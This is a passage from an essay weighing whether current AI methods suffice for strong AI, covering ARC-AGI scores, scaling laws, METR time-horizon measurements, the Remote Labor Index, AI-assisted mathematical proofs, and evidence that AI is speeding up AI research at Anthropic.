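Even without the extra memory, the best score rose from under 1% to 81.2% within a year. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so by Chollet's own measure it learned these games about as efficiently as people do. By December, these results should have changed the mind of anyone who had said in March that LLMs could not adapt to unfamiliar situations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the best-documented system, which uses a freely available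 LLM and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The paper attributes these scores to many small improvements rather than any single one, which suggests that the field's progress did not come from an unannounced invention. Developers don't publish everything they change in training, however, so one of them may still have made such an invention.

The games still don't settle the question of sample efficiency, because a model has learned an enormous amount before it starts. According to Balestriero and LeCun, the largest LLMs in their comparison trained on 15 to 18 trillion fragments of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, so the LLMs trained on more than 100,000 times as much language. Nobody knows how to adjust for the fact that the LLMs also learned far more than any child, including most of law and medicine and dozens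 of languages, or for whatever evolution has built into a child's brain.

Some researchers remove the head start by training small networks on the puzzles alone. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. These networks are far behind people, but it seems neural networks could still become a good deal more efficient.

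Perhaps strong AI doesn't need to learn as efficiently as people do. A machine that needs a thousand times as much practice can still outperform them if practice is easy to provide and every copy shares the result. This works for programming, where developers can generate endless exercises, but less well for jobs in which each case is different and the information is private or was never written down.

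ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. This continues the pattern of naming a new gap after each advance, which makes it hard to test the view that AI is missing an ingredient. To its credit, the foundation publishes each test before models can pass it, so anyone can say in advance what a high score would mean.

### Learning on the job

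Patel uses LLMs in his own work and says their main defect is that they don't get better at it. In a 2025 essay he compared them to a series of saxophone students who each play once and go home. Each new student has to learn from written notes about what the last one did wrong, and however good the notes are, none of them will ever learn to play. He argued that human employees are valuable mainly because they build up context and learn from their own mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's work on self-driving, made the same complaint that year.

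An LLM could in principle keep changing its weights as it works, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many skills, so a change that improves one can damage others. A company would also have to check that the model remained safe and reliable as it changed every day.

The simplest way round this is to keep everything in the context window. A window of a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) holds about 750,000 English words. If an office worker reads and hears 30,000 words a day, that is 25 working days. A longer job needs notes, a searchable record, or occasional retraining on what the model has done.

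ARC-AGI-3 happens to test Patel's saxophone argument, because the standard set-up leaves a model with only its own notes. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that way and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. So notes do lose a lot, as Patel said, but keeping the reasoning made up nearly all of the loss without any change to the weights. Frieder's agents also did well with files alone. They recorded which rules they had confirmed, which guesses they had ruled out and which pieces of code were worth reusing. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the competition's paper prize, gave the model a complete history of its observations and actions and let it search that history with code.

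These games last hours at most, and a player can write down everything that matters about them. Patel is thinking of months of work, in which an employee picks up a feel for what customers like or which colleague to ask. The ARC-AGI results show that continual learning over a few hours doesn't need a new invention. Showing the same for a year-long job would require comparing the first sales pitch with the five-hundredth, and the results don't include that comparison.

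### A brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain in order to make AI safer, proposes the most radical candidate, a learning algorithm that he thinks researchers have not yet discovered. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out nearly blank and runs more or less the same algorithm everywhere. The algorithm can't be very complicated, he argues, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. The genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it would fit on a CD or two, and only a small part of it can be about learning. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's basic design.

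Byrnes argues that an AI company that wanted to run a restaurant would collect emails and files from many successful ones and train a model on them, or perhaps build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. A person would rent a building and work out how to run the place. He expects brain-like AI to learn any job the way a person does, without a separate development project for each. He also guesses that it could learn from scratch, and run at human speed, on something like a single gaming graphics card.

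If this is true, LLMs could keep improving without giving us much evidence about when strong AI will arrive. It also means the ARC-AGI scores don't refute Byrnes, since he accepts that LLMs are impressive and will improve.

Byrnes's critics point out that the cortex and the transformer may both build a large model that predicts what comes next. If so, the gap could lie in the older parts of the brain that supply drives and rewards, and developers could add an equivalent to an LLM. They also note that researchers have tried other designs for language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, which roughly matched the transformer without clearly beating it. This suggests that all these designs run into the same limit, and that the choice of design matters less than scale. Byrnes can reply that they all learn in nearly the same way, by adjusting weights to predict text, so they would all share that method's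 limit.

The genome argument is good evidence that a compact learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that strong AI needs one, just as birds were weak evidence that aeroplanes needed feathers. Byrnes also has no testable algorithm, and no requirement as exact as Szilard's was in 1934.

### Inventions and extensions

Brain-like learning is the only one of the six that would clearly be a new invention. World models are the next closest, but JEPAs already exist and are still neural networks. If a large JEPA turned out to be necessary, researchers would have invented the architecture years before anyone saw its importance, as happened with the transformer. Symbolic reasoning is the furthest from a new invention, because LLMs gained it largely through tools and training that developers already had.

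Learning from experience is an extension of existing reinforcement learning when a computer can check the result, but nobody has a good method for goals that take years to judge. Continual learning could also be an extension if it came from better notes and regular retraining, but a network that learned safely from each day's work without forgetting would be an invention.

Chollet's case shows how much the answer depends on which advances people call breakthroughs. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) ranked AI reasoning systems alongside the invention of LLMs, and said that AGI still needed new ideas. Someone who thinks the enabling technology is already in hand would call the same systems an ordinary improvement.

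The sceptics also contradict one another. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) says that methods with human knowledge built in have repeatedly lost to general methods that use more computing power, while Marcus thinks researchers should build in more structure. They could both be right that there is a main obstacle, but they can't both be right about what it is.

A list of six gaps is less worrying the more they overlap. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being a real barrier that needs a new invention. The chance that at least one is real is then 74% (1 − 0.8^6) if the six are independent, but only 20% if they are all the same gap. Chollet, Patel, Byrnes and Sutton all want a machine that learns something new from limited experience, and Patel and Sutton both want it to keep what it has learned. So there may be only two or three separate gaps, which would make the chance 36% or 49%.

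## Does more of what the field already has still buy more ability?

Several of the gaps that sceptics point to would need no new invention if more spending on existing methods shrank them. Developers can spend more on pretraining (the stage where a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning, or running time for each answer. Pretraining has by far the longest record.

### Prediction error and skill

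In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, text and computation. Researchers call a formula for such a curve a *scaling law*. A simple one is

L = E + k / C^a

where L is the prediction error and C is the amount of computation in training. E is the part of the error that no amount of computation can remove, because nobody can be sure how a stranger will finish a sentence. Researchers find k and a by fitting the formula to measurements. In a power law like this, multiplying the computation by a given number always shrinks the removable part of the error, k / C^a, in the same proportion.

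Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a fuller version in 2022, with separate terms for weights and text. For their model Chinchilla, it gives an E of 1.69 and a removable part of 0.25. The removable part roughly halves each time computation grows a hundredfold, if developers increase weights and text equally. The error L is a logarithm, so it is easier to understand as e^−L, the probability that the model typically gives to the token that actually comes next.

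| Training computation (operations) | Prediction error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 14% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 16% |
| 6 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 17% |
| No limit | 1.69 | 18% |

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the published constants don't fit the original data well, so the table illustrates the shape of the curve better than it describes any real model.

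A small change in the average can go with a large change in what a model can do. A hundred times as much computation raises the average from 14% to 16%. But GPT-4, which used only about thirty times as much computation as Chinchilla, passed professional exams that earlier models had failed.

A model's average error can also keep falling at the expected rate whether or not the model learns a particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a certain kind of problem, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 95%. That improvement lowers its average error by only 0.00003, which is too little to notice on a graph.

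Many tasks also need a long run of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete twenty steps 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete them 82% of the time. Steady improvement in each step can therefore look like an ability appearing suddenly. Some skills also hardly appear in text, which is part of LeCun and Sutton's complaint. For these reasons, forecasting prediction error is not enough to forecast strong AI.

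### Bigger models, more practice and longer answers

Pretraining gets expensive quickly when each halving of the removable error takes a hundred times as much computation, but scaling it up may still be improving models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index of test results. Outsiders estimated that it was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd thought the faster progress could be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

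Reinforcement learning could grow very fast for a while because it started small. If it takes 1% of a training budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the next multiplies it by more than five. So gains that depend on expanding reinforcement learning tenfold every year or so should slow within a few years, unless the methods also improve.

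By August 2025 companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that progress on long programming tasks that year was perhaps 50% faster than in the past, without any very large jump. Progress had not plateaued, but it was slower than some people had expected from so much extra spending.

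Running time is the clearest example of a large gain followed by diminishing ones. In September 2024 OpenAI tested its first reasoning model, o1, on an American high-school mathematics competition. It solved 74% of the problems on average, against 12% for GPT-4o, which had come out four months earlier. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to work through problems, and using 64 times as much computation to answer them added nine percentage points. Developers also have to pay for running time with every answer, rather than once as with training.

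Whether reasoning models count as scaling or as an invention affects how to interpret all progress since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on each of four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three measures (Epoch's index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and the logarithm of the time horizon), the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead on these measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

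The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model five attempts at writing a program without outside tools, a kind of work that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But we would expect this pattern if training had mainly improved the skills that developers trained. The other three measures, where progress sped up, consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

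Scaling up the methods of 2023 would not by itself explain the break in the trend. But reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had known since 2022 that models did better when they wrote out their working. Longer running time, heavier reinforcement learning and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, so Epoch's data can't show which mattered most. Reasoning was probably about as important an invention as Watt's condenser, which engineers added to an engine that already worked. Anyone who extended the curves from before 2024 would have forecast too little progress, but would have been right that the earlier methods alone could not deliver more.

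### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence about longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks in software and research. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

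p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b is how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

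METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks and found much faster growth among recent models.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
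| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. With the old tasks, the doubling time from 2024 onward was 109 days.

A minute of human work isn't a constant unit of difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at about three and a half minutes, so AI crossed the easy stretch in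 2023 and 2024. But that can't explain the later growth, which came above thirty minutes, where progress is harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, had one of more than five hours, a doubling about every four months.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would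 be too short, and the trend would be wrong as well.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed timed attempts at only five of them, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. According to Todd, the longest task would have taken a person about 30 hours.

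Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already close to the limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, whose earlier forecast from the brain's computing power had been too cautious about growth rates, had moved to METR. In mid-January she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By early March she thought her programming forecasts were much too conservative. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

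In November, METR published new results based on much longer tasks, including some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range, although the new tasks make an exact comparison impossible.

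Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test requires some idea of what is worth measuring, and a computer can't check that automatically. This is the kind of failure one would expect if Sutton's argument is right.

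Time horizons also vary with the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming and scientific questions, but were growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a hundredfold gap is a delay of a little over two years. If most kinds of intellectual work are like computer use, their short horizons are weak evidence that anything basic is missing. Horizons for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling only about 0.6 times a year.

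### Half the time and four times in five

An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Todd puts Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% reliability, slightly higher than Cotra's figure, and at one hour for 80%. If METR's curve held at higher levels of reliability, the same model would have a 95% horizon of about three minutes. METR warns that measuring such high reliability directly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

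The 50% and 80% horizons have mostly grown at similar rates, so a task that models complete half the time today tends to become one they complete 80% of the time after some delay. For Opus 4.6, the gap between the horizons is nearly four doublings, or a bit more than a year at the recent pace. That delay looks manageable, but the 80% figures from real work look worse.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave the best model in September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). A fairer comparison matches each company's figure to the model it was using, and the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold. Naam also found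 that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

Part of this comes from the tasks, which METR describes as self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing how a project fits together. METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Staff also ask for things that nobody could do. If 15% of requests are impossible or hopelessly vague, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so a short 80% horizon may partly reflect the requests rather than the model. People also give models harder jobs as the models get better, which would hide some of the improvement over those four months.

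Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings. People who read METR's chart as a forecast of when AI could take over research jobs did not predict a gap that large, and it fits the missing-ingredient view better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides further evidence for that view. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead its benchmark index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

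Todd describes a reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might need little more to do so over several months. One of his readers disagreed, pointing out that being able to build a feature alone in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting years. Senior programmers learn much of what they know by living with earlier decisions and seeing which ones went wrong. If the reader is right, working over long horizons depends on learning on the job, which METR's tasks hardly test.

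### Whole projects from the freelance market

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues created the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure whether AI could do work that somebody had paid for. They collected 240 completed freelance projects, including product designs, architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional about 11 hours, and the average cost was more than $600. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

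The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Many of its competitors' failures were crude, such as corrupted files or a video that was a fraction of the required length. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This score is some of the best evidence that the field already has its enabling technology, because the projects are long, varied and mostly outside programming and mathematics. No computer can check, for example, whether an animation is good enough for a client. Anyone who believed in 2025 that progress would stay within work that computers can check should have expected a much lower score.

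The index also shows that a horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over directly to freelance work. GPT-6 Astra can finish about half of the METR tasks that take a person around a working week, yet it fails four in five of the index's freelance projects, half of which took a professional less than a day and a half. Its 50% horizon for such projects is probably a few hours at most.

Mazeika and colleagues left out several kinds of work so that judges could compare the results fairly. The index has no projects that require discussion with the client, teamwork or a person on site, and none whose success takes months to show, such as improving a website's ranking in search results. Every project begins with a complete brief and ends with a set of files, so an agent never has to ask what the client wants or remember what the client disliked last time. The index therefore can't test continual learning,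 and a score of 100% would still leave out much of what a freelancer does.

We also learn little from it about cost or trust. At a success rate of 41.3%, about four projects in ten succeed, but a client who doesn't know which ones has to check them all.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite end of the range, with 544 questions that are easy for most people. A mistake on one looks absurd in a system that can prove theorems. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

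The researchers wrote new questions in May and June, and kept a question only if at least one of five models of the time got it wrong in four attempts. They then built families of four closely related questions, so that a model could not pass by luck or by memorising one example. Of the 18 models they tested in the autumn, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all four versions. The gap between getting a question right at least once and getting it right every time ranged from 8 percentage points for the best model to 80 for the worst.

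The models' ordinary error rate can explain the fall to 86%. A family needs at least four correct answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The best models are therefore about as consistent as one would expect from their error rate, and perhaps more so, which would mean that their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

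Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, presumably because a model that has misread a picture bases its reasoning on the misreading. So although more running time has greatly improved results in mathematics, it does little to fix this kind of failure.

These mistakes fit the missing-ingredient view, but it has more trouble explaining why there were so few, because the questions were new and the researchers had looked for ones that were hard for models. However, some of the five earlier models were small and cheap, so the exam doesn't show how much the best models improved between June and November.

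### What each view failed to predict

Sceptics who expected LLMs to level off around 2025 were wrong. Within about a year, the best 50% horizon on METR's tasks rose from five hours to about forty, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold. Scores also rose on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which developers could not prepare for in detail. Anyone who thought a plateau was very likely should now have less confidence in the reasoning behind that forecast.

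The more cautious sceptics made no such forecast. Brooks says current methods may stop producing gains at some unknown point, and most respondents to the 2025 survey of AI researchers said only that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. Rising scores don't contradict either claim, but claims compatible with any amount of progress also gain little support when a model fails to design a useful test.

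People who think the field already has its enabling technology also have to explain a result that doesn't fit their view. If a model can complete a week's work on METR's tasks but is reliable for only about ten minutes at a time inside the company that made it, the tasks lack something that matters in real jobs. That could be context that better tools would supply, or the ability to learn a job.

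Some of the recent speedup may come from AI doing AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Some of the speedup probably came from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which gets harder to repeat as reinforcement learning takes up more of the budget. METR's figures had not shown a slowdown from that cause by November 2026. If the doubling time returns to seven months in 2027, the burst that began in 2024 will look like the one-off effect of a single invention, and further progress at that speed would need another.

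## Can AI make discoveries and speed up its own development?

An AI system might make the next invention. Some critics rule this out, arguing that present systems only rearrange what people already know. AI's record of discovery is evidence of how capable today's systems are. It also bears on how long the field would have to wait for any technology it still lacks, since a system that can do original research could help look for it. Someone who is certain that LLMs will never become strong AI could still expect strong AI soon if they think LLMs will help invent their replacement.

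### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A known formula estimates how many primes are below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a strict limit on the formula's error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

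On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as a paper.

Anthropic staff had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year. It improved a known result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes, but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Alpöge and a colleague then checked how Claude's work related to existing research. Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the full proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). So a professional number theorist steered the early part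 of the search and the AI did more of the work as it went on, though outsiders can't tell which of them had the decisive ideas.

People can tell that the proof is correct. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. The remaining risk is that the proof is valid but proves the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, and that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. He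 ran the checks with Claude's help, but the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever runs them.

The proof filled more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. But the length of Lean code is a poor guide to the length of an argument. In September, Claude had turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines, as Udinmwen (2026) describes in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, because the code had to spell out everything those pages took for granted. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, a version of the Riemann proof appeared with only 76,000 lines, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page as the first version. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked this shorter proof.

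The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which amounts to about a century of continuous work if all of them ran throughout.

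Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points out that human research came before those 88 hours, and how much OpenAI owed to it is in dispute. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force, also reached with a great deal of help from AI. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents carried out a plan that people had devised, which would still be remarkable but would be evidence of skill at execution more than of original ideas.

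The less famous VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. For a table with a hundred rows, each has about 10^158 terms when written out in full. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find it in a million steps or fewer. Since the late 1970s, researchers had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and on 23 November first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that they were right. Both come with Lean versions, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). People had supplied the question and decades of partial results. That two companies had proofs ready on the same day suggests that success didn't depend on one unusually gifted person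 guiding the AI.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the manuscripts contain solutions to or progress on 372 of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

Nobody had solved these problems before, so a 9% success rate is better than it sounds. Many people had probably tried and failed to solve some of them, but others had attracted little attention, and "progress" can mean much less than a solution. Still, these results are in one way better evidence about AI than the Riemann proof, because a person who types one prompt and leaves can't have steered the argument.

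Newman attributed such successes in 2025 to obscure theorems and long calculations. That explanation is much harder to believe for the Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had worked on for 167 years. The autumn's results don't yet pass the tougher test, in which specialists adopt a concept that an AI originated. People had posed all the famous problems, and by early December mathematicians had had only two weeks with the Riemann proof, hardly enough time to build on it.

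### Is mathematics a special case?

A reliable checker makes training easier and also helps with open problems, because a company can run many attempts and keep any that succeed. Suppose each attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The chance that ten thousand attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000, and the checker picks out the successes. If a company asked for business strategies instead, ten thousand attempts with the same success rate would include about ten good ones, but nobody would know which they were.

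Mathematics also needs no equipment, and its questions are stated precisely. A sceptic can therefore accept all of the autumn's proofs and still doubt that such a system could run a company, or find a missing ingredient of intelligence that nobody has been able to describe.

The usual reply is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Mathematicians could have recognised a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis at any time since 1859. A checker can confirm that each step is valid, but endlessly many valid steps lead nowhere, so a system that searches blindly will never finish. It needs a way to judge which ideas are promising, and that ability may carry over to other subjects. The models also work where a computer can't check them. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code for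 a proof checker.

So far, some of this progress has carried over to work that only people can judge. Models have improved quickly at freelance projects of this kind, but when models designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

In biology, by contrast, a search of data can finish long before anyone knows what it has found. Bacteria use a system called CRISPR to cut up the DNA of viruses, and people have adapted it for editing genes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. In early October nobody knew what the new system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). To find out, somebody has to make the enzymes and test them in a laboratory, and faster chips won't speed up the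 cell growth this work depends on.

There was also doubt about who had found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

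Credit is disputed in both the Navier–Stokes and enzyme cases. Nobody doubts the Navier–Stokes theorem, but the importance of the enzyme discovery is also uncertain. Most research is closer to the biology than to the mathematics in this respect, and AI research falls somewhere between them. A program can measure within hours whether a change makes training cheaper, but it may take months of use to find out whether a model has become better at learning a job.

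### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and took no payment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of training computation, hiring, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They did not ask to try those models.

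Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results:

| METR's estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
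| The same index, analysed in other ways | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times | |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

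The figure of 1.4 for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggest, in which case the company's models have improved less since then than they appear to have, and much of the apparent doubling isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend is the better guide.

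Scores for Anthropic's later, unreleased models make a lasting change in its pace of progress more likely. With only the public models, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace.

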